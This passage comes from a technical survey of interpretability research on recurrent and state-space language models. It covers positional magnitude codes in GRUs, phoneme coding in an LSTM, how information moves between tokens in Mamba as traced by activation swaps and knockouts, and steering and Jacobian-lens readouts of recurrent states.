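where $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the directions of the three tokens. For this number to ignore the first token, $v \cdot x$ would have to be the same for all tokens, but then it would not reveal the third token either.

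A swap fails for the same reason. For example, we could try to change "b a b" into "b a d" using the state of "c b d", which is (−1, 0.09), as the source. If we copy the source's second number into the base state, the state becomes (0.10, 0.09) and the network outputs "a c c". If we copy the first number instead, it outputs "b c c". The correct edit subtracts b and adds d at the scale of the third position, which changes the state by 0.01 × (0, −2) to (0.10, 0.99). The network then outputs "b a d".

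### The learned edit

In a trained GRU, neither the token directions nor the scales are known in advance, so the team learned both. To replace the token at position $j$, they changed the final hidden vector to

$$h' = h + s_j \circ (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g \circ \gamma^{j} + \beta j + b.$$

The vectors $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ come from a learned dictionary that has one entry per symbol and is separate from the GRU's input embeddings. The vectors $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ each have one number per hidden unit, so the scale can fade at a different rate in each unit.

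With 64 units, this edit produced the intended sequence in 87 percent of trials. When the team fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, which makes the scale in every unit grow by 1 from each position to the next, accuracy was 21 percent. The control therefore shows that the edit needs a learned dependence on position, but it does not test a scale that ignores position.

The edit's success probably doesn't come from a larger search space. For 64 units, the edit has 2,176 adjustable numbers, while the rotation and assignment scores together have 2,656 (2,016 for the rotation and 640 for the scores). The edit also has to work without information about the other tokens in the sequence.

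This method has no source run, so it is not an interchange intervention in the usual sense. Csordás and colleagues show that it is equivalent to one under a suitable non-linear alignment map, which decodes the hidden vector into a list of dictionary entries plus a remainder. Swapping one entry and reassembling the vector gives exactly the formula above. But the new value comes from the dictionary, whereas a linear swap copies values the GRU computed on a source input. The equivalence also requires correct decoding, and the team's decoder recovered about 97 percent of sequences.

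### Items that become readable only during writing

In the two-number example, the second token does not affect what the output layer selects until the network has written and subtracted the first. The hidden vector can therefore contain a token that a classifier cannot detect. To test this in trained GRUs with 64 units, the team trained several decoders to recover the whole sequence from the final hidden vector. For comparison, they did the same with GRUs trained without feedback, which received only blank tokens while writing.

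| Decoder | GRU trained with feedback | GRU trained without feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear classifier | 1% | 89% |
| Small feed-forward network | 4% | 95% |
| New GRU without feedback | 25% | 98% |
| New GRU with feedback | 98% | 100% |
| Decoder that subtracts each token it finds | 97% | 96% |

With feedback, an alignment for "the second token" therefore has to specify a writing step. At the second writing step, the output layer can read the token directly. At the end of reading, an alignment map can find it only after decoding and removing the first token. To find the ninth token, the map has to decode and remove eight tokens, one after another.

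Under the magnitude code, forcing a wrong token can also change the tokens that follow. If the experimenter feeds back a instead of b after the first step of the worked example, the network subtracts the wrong vector. The state becomes (−0.90, 1.01), and the next token is b instead of a. A network that stores each position in a separate slot and steps through the slots without using the feedback would still output a. Forcing one wrong token and scoring the rest of the sequence could therefore help distinguish these mechanisms without a learned alignment.

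The results from GRUs without feedback are also relevant to why small networks use magnitudes. Csordás and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the space for a separate direction for every combination of token and position, which would take about 300 directions (30 × 9 is in fact 270), compared with 30 for the magnitude code. But only one token occupies a position at a time, so 30 tokens can share a subspace of a few dimensions. GRUs without feedback repeated practically every sequence with 64 units, and swaps of pair subspaces worked in 95 percent of trials, so 64 units are enough for a largely linear code. Limited space may still favour the magnitude code, but networks need feedback to use it.

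Stored items interfere with each other in networks that cannot remove them one by one. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes theoretical work on small recurrent networks that must report an input from a fixed number of steps ago. In a linear network, every input of the wrong age that overlaps with the direction being read adds to the expected error. If the readout sets negative values to zero, inputs that point away from that direction cause no such error. When there are too many features for a two-dimensional state, the network tends either to keep a feature at all the required ages or to drop it altogether.

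### Why the magnitude edit also works on large networks

The magnitude edit reached 94 percent in networks with 1,024 units, where separate subspaces explain the behaviour perfectly. It reached 98 percent in networks of that size trained without feedback, even though Csordás and colleagues say networks trained this way cannot learn the magnitude code.

The likely reason is that the scale can differ between units. Suppose one unit stores only the first of two tokens and another stores only the second. With $g = 0$, $\beta = -1$ and $b = 2$, the formula gives the first unit a scale of 1 at position 1 and 0 at position 2. With $\beta = 1$ and $b = -1$, it gives the second unit the opposite pattern. The "magnitude" edit then acts on separate slots, one for each token.

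The match is only approximate for nine positions. With positive $\gamma$, each unit's curve can bend in only one direction, so it cannot be 1 at position 5 and 0 everywhere else. But the gates in the large networks close in order from the first position to the last, and Csordás and colleagues suggest that many units with different curves can together approximate this pattern closely enough. The edit did much worse in small networks without feedback, where the gates can follow other patterns, scoring 41 percent at 64 units.

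So the 87 percent at 64 units would not have identified the mechanism on its own. The evidence for a magnitude code in those networks also includes the failed searches for both kinds of subspace, the gradual closing of the gates, and the fact that decoders work only if they remove tokens one at a time. The failed searches count as evidence because the same search succeeded on networks of the same size without feedback. The networks with 128 units are harder to classify. Swapping pairs worked in 54 percent of trials, the magnitude edit worked in 89 percent, and a linear classifier recovered 31 percent of the sequences, so these networks may combine several codes.

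### How general the finding is

The study addressed the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions. Lewis Smith's *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) distinguishes a weak version, that some or many features are represented this way, from a strong version, that all or nearly all are. The small GRUs are a counterexample to the claim about all features, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists them as one. Lee, Canby and colleagues argue that any such claim needs to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. The repeat task supports this, because even GRUs with the same number of units, 64, store the list differently depending on whether they receive their own output.

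The magnitude code suits recall in forward or reverse order, but not tasks that need items in an arbitrary order. Csordás and colleagues tested only GRUs on one simple task, and only the smallest networks depended on the code. They suspect that LSTMs, state-space models and transformers could also learn it, and that large language models may be under similar pressure because they fit so many features into a relatively small residual stream.

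Numerical precision also limits the length of the list. With a factor of 0.4 per position, the ninth token has a scale of 0.0007. In bf16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so one unit could not hold both the first token and the ninth. The GRUs still learned the code easily in that format, perhaps because many units store the same information.

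Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) have since tested the conjecture about LSTMs. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, they studied a pretrained LSTM that reads an English word as a series of phonemes and then repeats it. They measured how much each phoneme changed the state. The change was largest for the first phoneme and shrank over the word, as the magnitude code predicts, whereas untrained networks showed no such decline. But the direction of the change for a given phoneme also rotated with its position, so that the directions at distant positions were almost at right angles.

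The team therefore added a rotation to the edit. It groups the coordinates of the state into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the position, while the scale fades exponentially. They call this a "spiral" code. Most of the edits changed a real word into a made-up one or the reverse:

| Edit | Made-up word as target | Real word as target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate subspaces | 0.000 | 0.102 |
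| Pair subspaces | 0.173 | 0.227 |
| Magnitude | 0.631 | 0.901 |
| Magnitude and rotation | 0.723 | 0.927 |

The rotation helped most from the fourth phoneme on, where the fading scales are hard to tell apart. The exponentially fading scale reached 0.64 without the rotation, so it accounts for most of the improvement.

The two codes overlap, because a scale that fades at different rates in different units also changes the direction. If a token is (1, 1) at the first position and the next position multiplies its two numbers by 0.1 and 0.5, the result is (0.1, 0.5), which points about 34 degrees away. The exact form of the scale is also uncertain. In a comparison that fit each model only once, a scale that changed linearly with position was about as accurate as the original formula (0.658 and 0.650). A model that gave each position its own mixture of two shared vectors, with no assumed rule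 linking the positions, reached 0.723, almost the same as the spiral's 0.729. With eight shared vectors, accuracy was 0.780.

The targets also affect the scores. When both words were real, the magnitude edit and the spiral edit each succeeded in more than 99 percent of trials. Excluding made-up words with three-phoneme sequences not found in the training words raised the accuracy of the spiral edit from 0.722 to 0.866. Momeni and colleagues conclude that the statistics of English shape the positional code. Alternatively, the decoder, trained only on English words, may correct small errors in the edited state when the result sounds like English and make them worse when it doesn't.

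The team also edited the LSTM's memory cell and hidden vector separately, using the version with eight shared vectors. On the filtered targets, editing only the memory cell worked in 88.8 percent of trials, almost as often as editing both vectors, and editing only the hidden vector never worked. All these results come from one trained network with 128 units. Given the effect of size in the GRUs, some other networks probably store the phonemes differently.

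## Tracing how Mamba carries information from token to token

Unlike a one-layer GRU, a Mamba language model has dozens of layers, each with its own recurrent state and convolution buffer. An experimenter must therefore find which layer stores a piece of information, at which token it enters the state, and at which token the model reads it out. Four studies from 2024 and 2025 traced these routes with swaps. Three of them found that information enters the state one token later than expected, which can make a correct hypothesis fail its test.

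### Inside a Mamba block

A block starts from the residual stream at token $t$, rescaled to a standard size and written here as $r_t$. It multiplies this vector by two matrices:

$$a_t = W_a r_t, \qquad g_t = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g r_t).$$

SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The vector $a_t$ goes on to the recurrence, while the gate $g_t$ bypasses it. A short convolution then mixes $a_t$ with the same vector from the three preceding tokens, using separate weights for each channel (each entry of the vector). Leaving out a constant term,

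$$c_t = \mathrm{SiLU}\big(w_0 \circ a_t + w_1 \circ a_{t-1} + w_2 \circ a_{t-2} + w_3 \circ a_{t-3}\big).$$

This $c_t$ is the "current input" from which the layer computes $\Delta_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$. Each channel has its own short row of state entries. $B_t$ determines which entries the layer writes to, and $C_t$ determines which it reads from. Finally, the block multiplies the recurrence's output $y_t$ by the gate $g_t$, applies another matrix $W_o$, and adds the result, $o_t = W_o(y_t \circ g_t)$, to the residual stream.

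Only the convolution and the recurrence move information between tokens. A swap at each point in the block therefore tests something different:

| Value swapped at token $t$ | What changes inside the block | What the swap tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convolution input $a_t$ | $c_t$ to $c_{t+3}$, and through them all later states | Does the layer pass on anything from token $t$? |
| One convolution term, such as $w_1 \circ a_{t-1}$ | $c_t$ | Did the information come from one token back? |
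| Convolution output $c_t$ | What the layer keeps, writes and reads at $t$ | Does the information enter the state at $t$? |
| Step size $\Delta_t$ | How much the layer keeps and writes at $t$ | Does the layer write too weakly or erase too much here? |
| $B_t$ | Which state entries receive the new value | Where in the state does the layer put it? |
| $C_t$ | $y_t$ only | What does token $t$ look up? |
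| State $s_t$ | $y_t$ and all later states | Has the layer stored the information by now? |
| Recurrence output $y_t$ | The block's output at $t$ | Does the recurrence deliver the information to token $t$? |
| Gate $g_t$ | The block's output at $t$ | Does the token's own content control what gets through? |
| Block output $o_t$ | The residual stream at $t$ | Does anything the block adds at $t$ matter? |

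In their phone-book experiment, Yarden and colleagues also swapped the whole representation that enters the block, which changes $B_t$ and $C_t$ as well as the step sizes. As they extended this swap to more layers, accuracy rose much as it had when they swapped only the step sizes. The step sizes therefore seem to account for most of the failure in the layers that mattered.

### Blocking the route between two tokens

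In a transformer, an experimenter can cut the connection from token $k$ to a later token $q$ by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity. This method, attention knockout, has no direct equivalent in Mamba, which has no attention scores. But the recurrence is linear, so the part of $y_q$ that comes from $c_k$ has an exact formula:

$$C_q\,A_q A_{q-1} \cdots A_{k+1}\,B_k\,c_k.$$

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried subtracting this term in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters. The model could often still refer to token $k$, both when copying text and when recalling facts, because the convolution also puts information from $a_k$ into the vectors $c_{k+1}$, $c_{k+2}$ and $c_{k+3}$, which carry it to token $q$. Subtracting this information as well is difficult because SiLU combines the contributions of neighbouring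 tokens non-linearly.

As a substitute for attention knockout, Sharma and colleagues replaced $a_k$ with its average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, so the layer could no longer pass on anything specific to token $k$. This is less precise than attention knockout because it cuts token $k$ off from all later tokens, not only from $q$. It also changes $B$, $C$ and the step sizes at the next three tokens, which may disturb how the layer stores those tokens.

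In principle, an experimenter could cut a single route by computing the layer twice, once normally and once with $a_k$ replaced, and taking only $y_q$ from the second computation. This would account for the convolution without having to separate the tokens' contributions. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) also adapts attention knockout to Mamba and Mamba-2.

### Recalling a fact

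Sharma and colleagues used these tools to find out how the model completes prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played". In the base run, the prompt named Pelé instead. They measured how much of the probability of "basketball" a swap restored:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \frac{p_{\text{swap}} - p_{\text{base}}}{p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{base}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it restored the full probability. The averages covered 400 facts from six relations, such as the city where a company has its headquarters.

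Swapping the residual stream had strong effects at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in late layers. At the end of the prompt, the effect was negligible up to layer 46 and then jumped to 1.

The averaging method gave consistent results. Across 700 facts, the team blocked the subject's tokens in ten layers at a time, which did the most damage in the earliest layers and around layers 43 to 48. One would expect the subject's information to move to the end of the prompt in those layers. Blocking the other tokens, which specify the relation, in early-middle layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 50 percent.

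The individual components were harder to tell apart. The recurrence output $y$ had a large effect only at the end of the prompt, as attention does in transformers. The gate's effect was stronger at the subject, but still weak. In Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size used for comparison, the feed-forward layers mattered at the subject and not at the end. No part of Mamba specialised so clearly. The team also restored the residual stream at the subject while holding one component at its base values. In layers up to about 27, holding the whole block output reduced the effect most, followed by the gate and then the recurrence output.

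Editing the weights did not single out one component either. A small change to $W_a$, $W_g$ or $W_o$ at many early and middle layers could insert a new fact, though changing $W_o$ worked best. The single-component swaps also give only approximate layer locations, because each one covered a window of ten layers.

### Names that enter the state one token late

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studied a smaller model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers, numbered from 0. Their prompts had the form "Anna, Ben and Cara went to the park. Cara and Anna gave a book to". The right answer is the name missing from the second sentence, here "Ben". The model answered about 96 percent of the prompts correctly.

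When they swapped a block's input between prompts that differed in one name, layers 0 and 39 had the largest effects. Setting each layer's output to zero identified the same two layers. To find out which layers move information between tokens, they replaced the convolution inputs of all layers, at all tokens, with those from the source run. They then restored the layers one by one, always choosing the one that improved accuracy most, until accuracy reached about 90 percent. Layers 39 and 15 were in every resulting set, but layer 0 was missing from 82 percent of them, so it apparently processes each name mostly at that name's own position.

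They then swapped each term of the convolution in layer 39 separately. The effect came from the term $w_1 \circ a_{t-1}$ at the token *after* the name, so in the example, "Anna" enters the layer's state at the comma. Consistent with this, swapping the state itself affected the answer only from the token after the name onwards.

An idealised layer shows how this shift can mislead an experimenter. Suppose that its convolution passes on only the previous token, and that base and source differ only in one name, which a comma follows:

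| Value swapped in this layer | Swap at the name | Swap at the comma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block input or convolution input | Changes the answer | No effect |
| Convolution output | No effect | Changes the answer |
| State after the token | No effect | Changes the answer |

When Mamba has just read "Anna", the name is in the convolution buffer but not yet in the state. Swapping only the state at that point has no effect, because the buffer still contains the base's name and writes it into the state at the next token. An experimenter who assumes that the state already holds the name could conclude that the layer does not store it at all. A successful swap at the comma could also be mistaken for evidence that the model stores something about punctuation.

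Attention knockout by subtraction has the same problem. In this layer, the term for $c_k$ carries information from token $k-1$, so subtracting it removes the wrong token's information. Swapping before the convolution avoids the problem, and so does swapping the state and the buffer together. If neither is possible, the experimenter should test the next few tokens as well.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also used the shift to rewrite names. For each name at each position in the prompt, they averaged layer 39's convolution output at the token after the name over 50 to 100 examples. Subtracting the old name's average and adding a new one made the new name score higher than the original in more than 95 percent of prompts. Because this edit uses averages instead of a single source run, the result concerns what all occurrences of a name have in common.

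Averages from the first three name positions were interchangeable, but they worked much worse for the names in the second sentence. The layer's input therefore seems to distinguish a first mention from a repetition without recording the order of the first mentions. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso note that the model may instead encode the order, with other circuits correcting the mismatch.

### A repeated pair

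The same shift appears when a model continues a repeated sequence. If a text contains the pair A B and later another A, a language model tends to predict B, a behaviour called induction. In transformers, one attention head copies information about A to the position of B. A head in a later layer then attends from the second A to that position and copies B from it.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) looked for the equivalent in a 24-layer Mamba model with 130 million parameters. They used path patching, which swaps one value but lets the change reach the output only along chosen routes, in this case routes that avoid the states of other layers. The source run had a different token in place of B. They swapped each layer's state just before the second A, so the swap could affect only what the layer had stored before that information was needed.

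They tested 128 random sequences at each of five distances between the two As, from 8 to 128 tokens. Swapping the state of layer 17 lowered the score of B by 8.1 to 10.2 points, depending on the distance, while swapping the state of layer 20 lowered it by 0.7 to 2.0 points. These scores are logits, which the model converts to probabilities by exponentiating, so a drop of 9 points reduces B's odds against a token with an unchanged score by a factor of about 8,000.

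Wang and colleagues then worked backwards through layer 17:

| Value swapped in layer 17 | Token changed in the source | Position with a large effect | Drop in B's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convolution output | B | The token after B | 9.1 to 16.8 |
| Convolution input | B | B | 9.1 to 15.2 |
| Convolution input | A | A | 8.3 to 11.4 |

Swapping the convolution output at A or B had almost no effect. The convolution therefore combines A and B at the token after B, where the layer writes them into its state. Wang and colleagues call this shift "off-by-one" and also found it for names in the indirect-object task. Path patching blocked routes through the states of other layers, so the experiment would have missed a mechanism that uses the states of two layers in turn.

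### Storing a pair or looking it up at the end

These studies each examined one Mamba model. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained small models with seven architectures on associative recall. In this task, a sequence lists pairs of keys and values, then repeats one of the keys, and the model must output the matching value. For example, the answer to "K 4 M 7 P 2 M" is 7. The actual sequences had 32 pairs, with keys and values drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols.

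A two-layer model can solve the task in two ways. The first layer can record at the 7 that it followed M, so that the second layer can find the 7 when the question arrives. Alternatively, the first layer can carry the answer straight to the final token, leaving nothing for the second layer to look up. Both give the same outputs, so measuring accuracy doesn't show which one the model uses.

An interchange intervention can. In the base run, another key replaces the M before the 7, so the model can no longer answer. The source run has the original sequence. Arora and colleagues copied the input of the second layer from the source run into the base run at a single position:

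- If the swap at the value (the 7) restores the answer, the first layer had already stored the pair there. The model has not yet seen the question at that point, so it must have made the association in advance.
- If the swap at the final token restores the answer, the first layer had already looked the value up.
- If the swap at the key (the first M) restores the answer, the second layer does both the association and the lookup.

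The team trained models with 16 to 256 dimensions and kept the best learning rate for each. At 256 dimensions, the average probability of the right answer, in percent, was:

| Architecture | Source run | Base run | Swap at key | Swap at value | Swap at final token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
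| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, a form of attention that takes less compute and can run as a recurrence. It stores the pair at the value, as the transformer does. Mamba and DeltaNet, another linear-attention model, come fairly close in accuracy but have the answer at the final token after one layer. The exception was a Mamba model with 32 dimensions, where the swap at the key restored 70.9 points of its 74.4 percent accuracy, so the answer reached the final token in the second layer. Hyena also has the answer at the final token after one layer, though it solves the task only part of the time. BaseConv and H3 hardly learned the task, so their swaps are not very informative.

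Results from one-layer models support this reading. With 256 dimensions, a one-layer Mamba answered 96 percent of the questions correctly, and a two-layer one answered 91 percent. The transformer and Based failed with one layer, as expected if they need one layer to store the pair and another to find it.

### What happens inside Mamba's single layer

A successful swap at the final token shows that the first layer retrieved the answer, but not how. The recurrence formula suggests an explanation. When the layer stores an item, $B_k$ works like an address and $c_k$ is the content. At the final token, the layer looks up the address $C_q$, and the stored items whose addresses match it contribute most to the output.

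To store 7 under the address M, the layer needs information about both tokens at the same step. But it computes $B_k$ from $c_k$, so without a convolution, $B_k$ and $c_k$ would both depend on only one token. Arora and colleagues tested this by shortening or removing Mamba's convolution, which usually covers four tokens. Models with a convolution over two or more tokens learned the task, while those with a one-token convolution or none failed.

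The team then repeated the swaps inside the layers, at the output of the convolution. Ten of the trained Mamba models had learned enough of the task to analyse. In nine of them, the first layer moved the information about the key to the *next* key, P in the example. In the other model, the second layer moved it to the value. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does perform induction, in that it first associates the key with the value and then looks up the pair. It does both within one layer, using the convolution for the association and the recurrence for the lookup.

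This association forms inside the first layer, one token after the value. The first round of swaps missed it because they were made between the layers, at the value token.

The shift does not seem necessary for the task. A convolution over two tokens covers only 7 and P when it reaches P, and what a layer writes does not depend on its own earlier state. Models with this shorter convolution still learned the task within the first layer, so they presumably combined M and 7 at the 7. The longer convolution makes the shift possible, but none of the three studies explains why training produces the shift.

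### When the key and the value are not neighbours

In associative recall, the value always follows its key directly, which suits a short convolution. Text is less regular. In "Mary, who had just arrived, ordered soup", for example, five words separate the person from the food. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a second task, Associative Treecall, in which a random grammar generates nested groups of symbols. The last symbol of each group is the "parent" of the others. In "c e f q p", the group "e f q" may be nested inside the group that ends in p. The model must then answer p when asked about c, and q when asked about e. The distance between a symbol and its parent varies, so the model can't rely on a fixed offset.

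Mamba matched or outperformed all the other architectures on this task at every size. The swaps mostly divided the models as before, with the transformer, Based and BaseConv storing the association at the value, and Mamba and the other models retrieving the answer directly in one layer. Some pairs are more likely than others under the grammar, so models could often guess the answer even in the base run. A restored answer is therefore weaker evidence here than in associative recall.

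This time, Mamba still learned the task without the convolution, scoring 93.4 percent at 256 dimensions, slightly above Based's 92.2 percent. The swap at the value now restored most of the performance, so Mamba had switched to the two-layer method that transformers use. It could have used this method for associative recall too, but it failed to learn that task without a convolution. How information moves through Mamba therefore depends on the task as well as the architecture.

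The transformer's method did not clearly generalise better. When the team withheld 20 percent of the possible question-and-answer pairs from training, the transformer's accuracy at 256 dimensions was 95.6 percent on familiar pairs and 68.1 percent on new ones. Mamba and the transformer both generalised better than most of the other architectures, despite their different methods. For most architectures, the swaps gave similar results on familiar and new pairs.

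### Why the studies seem to disagree

Wang and colleagues describe Mamba and transformers as using the same induction algorithm, while Arora and colleagues found in their first swaps that the two fell into different groups. These results are compatible. Both studies find that Mamba associates two tokens and later looks up the pair, and that it can do both within a single layer. Whether Mamba and transformers share an algorithm depends on whether the high-level model specifies only these two operations or also the layer and token where each takes place.

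The factual-recall results also fit with the shift, although Sharma and colleagues found strong effects at the last token of the subject and not at the token after it. They swapped the residual stream before the next layer's convolution, so their swap included whatever that convolution later moved to the next token. Recalling a fact from the weights also does not require associating two arbitrary tokens from the prompt, so there is less reason to expect Mamba to differ from transformers.

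### Mamba-2 and later models

The 2024 studies used the original Mamba, and Mamba-2 changes the order of operations. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) and *StateX* (2025) describe Mamba-2's convolution, which acts on the content, $B_t$, and $C_t$, but not on the step sizes. Mamba-2 also groups its channels into heads, and all state entries in a head decay at the same rate.

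This creates another way to miss a shifted variable. If a Mamba-2 layer writes "Anna" at the comma, the step size at the comma determines how strongly it does so. That step size comes from the comma's representation, so swapping the step size at "Anna" would test the wrong write. The phone-book experiment was less affected by this problem because Yarden and colleagues swapped the step sizes at ten consecutive digits. Even if the writes were shifted by one token, nine of the ten digits would have entered the state within that window.

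A model may also have more than one set of components that matters. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied the "state sink", the tendency of step sizes to be especially large at boundary tokens such as line breaks. In the original Mamba, the channels that responded most strongly to these tokens also carried the causal effect. In Mamba-2, switching off an almost entirely different set of heads had at least as large an effect as switching off the heads a probe had picked out. Researchers who test only the most active heads in Mamba-2 could therefore mistake one of several sets for the whole mechanism.

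Yarden and colleagues reported in October 2026 that the only open Mamba-3 models were small research versions, which could not reliably do the phone-book task. They expect Mamba-3 to behave similarly because its gating follows comparable principles, but they have not tested this.

Hybrid models also contain attention layers, which can pass a name directly to later tokens even when the Mamba layers are blocked. To cut a token off completely, an experimenter would have to replace its convolution inputs in the Mamba layers and use attention knockout in the attention layers.

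## Editing Mamba's recurrent state and its residual stream

The swaps described so far located information in Mamba by copying values from one run into another. Researchers have also used steering, which needs no source run. They push the state in a chosen direction and check whether the output changes accordingly. Steering can show that a state influences the output, but it is weaker evidence than a swap about the network's algorithm, because the experimenter chooses the new value instead of copying one the network computed.

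### Steering with averages and with multipliers

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025), in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, introduced a version of steering for recurrent states. They recorded the state on answers that showed a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and on answers that did not, and added a multiple of the difference between the two averages:

$$s' = s + \alpha\,(\bar s_{\text{with}} - \bar s_{\text{without}}).$$

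For comparison, Paulo and colleagues also steered the residual stream. At the best layer, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. Steering the state and the residual stream together usually had a slightly larger effect, but it was always smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. They suggest that a residual edit already changes what the layers store, so editing the state as well adds little.

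They also tried a single edit on RWKV, another recurrent language model. Just before the model's reply, they added the difference between the states for "Use French" and "Write in English", and the model told its story about a dog in French. This is one selected example, but the edit's effect evidently lasted for many tokens.

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, multiplied activations instead of adding to them. In a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, they identified layer 20 as a bottleneck and selected the 668 of its 768 activation components that varied most across texts. They set each one to zero in turn, then applied a factor of 5 to the 435 whose removal did the most damage and a factor of 2 to another 155. They report an average improvement of 8.27 percent across seven state-space models and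 six benchmarks. In a finer analysis, they attributed much of the bottleneck to a parameter that sets the layer's step sizes, which Yarden and colleagues also scaled in their phone-book experiment.

The controls support the paper's choice of layer more than its reported gain. On a test of instruction following, amplifying layer 20 left accuracy at the baseline of 72.5 percent. The same treatment in four neighbouring layers lowered it to between 59 and 69 percent, and amplifying random components of layer 20 lowered it to 67 percent. The lack of improvement at layer 20 is hard to reconcile with the paper's largest reported gain, 17.5 percent, which was on the same test. Since the method amplifies 590 of 768 components at once, it also can't show what any one of them represents.

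### Reading words from a recurrent state

More targeted edits need a direction for each concept. The Jacobian lens provides one for every word that is a single token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed it for transformers. For each layer $\ell$, they measure how a small change to the residual stream at token $t$ changes the final layer at that token and later ones, and average the result over 1,000 texts:

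$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's output layer gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. The lens also gives each word a direction in the residual stream, and a small push in that direction raises the word's score on average. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that a single token can be ambiguous, since "photo" could indicate photography or photoperiodism. The lens works well only in a middle range of layers.

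Wang and Reid extended the lens to recurrent states with the readout-only and full-path Jacobians introduced earlier. If $r_t$ is the state's effect through the layer's output at token $t$, the readout-only lens averages $r_t$, and the full-path lens averages

$$g_t = r_t + g_{t+1}A_{t+1}.$$

The difference matters most for parts of the state that fade slowly. If $r_t$ is constant, the total effect over a long text is about 10 times $r_t$ for a state entry with a retention factor of 0.9, and about 2 times $r_t$ for an entry with a factor of 0.5. The full-path lens therefore gives the slower-fading entry five times as much weight relative to the faster-fading one.

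Wang and Reid tested Mamba-1 with 2.8 billion parameters, Mamba-2 with 2.7 billion, and two variants of Mamba-3 with 1.5 billion each. They also included the transformer Pythia-2.8B and Nemotron 3.5, a hybrid with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. They checked whether the lens could find concepts that the prompts called for but did not ask the model to output, such as an intermediate result in arithmetic. Each concept's score depends on its best rank in any layer. It is 1 if the lens ranks the concept first, 0.5 if the best rank is 10, and 0 if the concept never reaches the top 100. The results for Mamba-2 with the full-path lens were:

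| Task | Residual stream | State | Both combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multi-step facts | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual mapping | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |

On order of operations, reading the state scored 0.795 and reading the residual stream scored 0.460, but this gap is partly due to a weak baseline. Two older lenses that also read the residual stream scored 0.647 and 0.666, so the state's real advantage is closer to 0.13. Scrambling the state's coordinates lowered its score to 0.164, which means the advantage does not come from having more numbers to search.

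A concept can also stay readable in the state when it is not readable in the residual stream. One prompt referred to the US state that is home to the Space Needle and ended in "shares its northern border with", which Mamba-2 correctly completed with "Canada". In layer 28, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 in every layer during "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token.

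The Seattle example was selected, and others look different. In a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" became readable in the residual stream near the end but never entered the state's top 100, and the model still answered correctly. The Seattle example also doesn't show that the model uses the city. To find the northern neighbour, the model needs to know that the Space Needle is in Washington, and it could store "Seattle" as a by-product.

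For a more systematic test, Wang and Reid used longer lists. As the models read 80 words, they counted how many earlier words were among the lens's top five in at least one layer. Near the end of the list, the average was 7.5 for Mamba-1's state, 6.7 for Mamba-2's state and 5.9 for the state of a Mamba-3 variant, compared with 2.1 for Pythia's residual stream. These counts don't measure total memory, because they depend on which layers are read. When Wang and Reid had read only some of Mamba-1's layers, they found 0.3 words instead of 7.5.

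An ablation test raises doubts about whether Mamba-2 needs the readable directions. Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the most active lens directions from the state at each token, in all 33 layers of the middle half of the network. All 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The model may have had another copy of the information, or may not use those directions for these questions.

### Three formulas for replacing a concept

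To replace one concept with another, take the vector $x$ to be edited, the lens direction $a$ of the old concept and the direction $b$ of the new one, both with length 1. Wang and Reid compared three edits:

$$x_{\text{signed}} = x + (x\cdot a)(b-a), \qquad x_{\text{guarded}} = x + |x\cdot a|\,(b-a),$$

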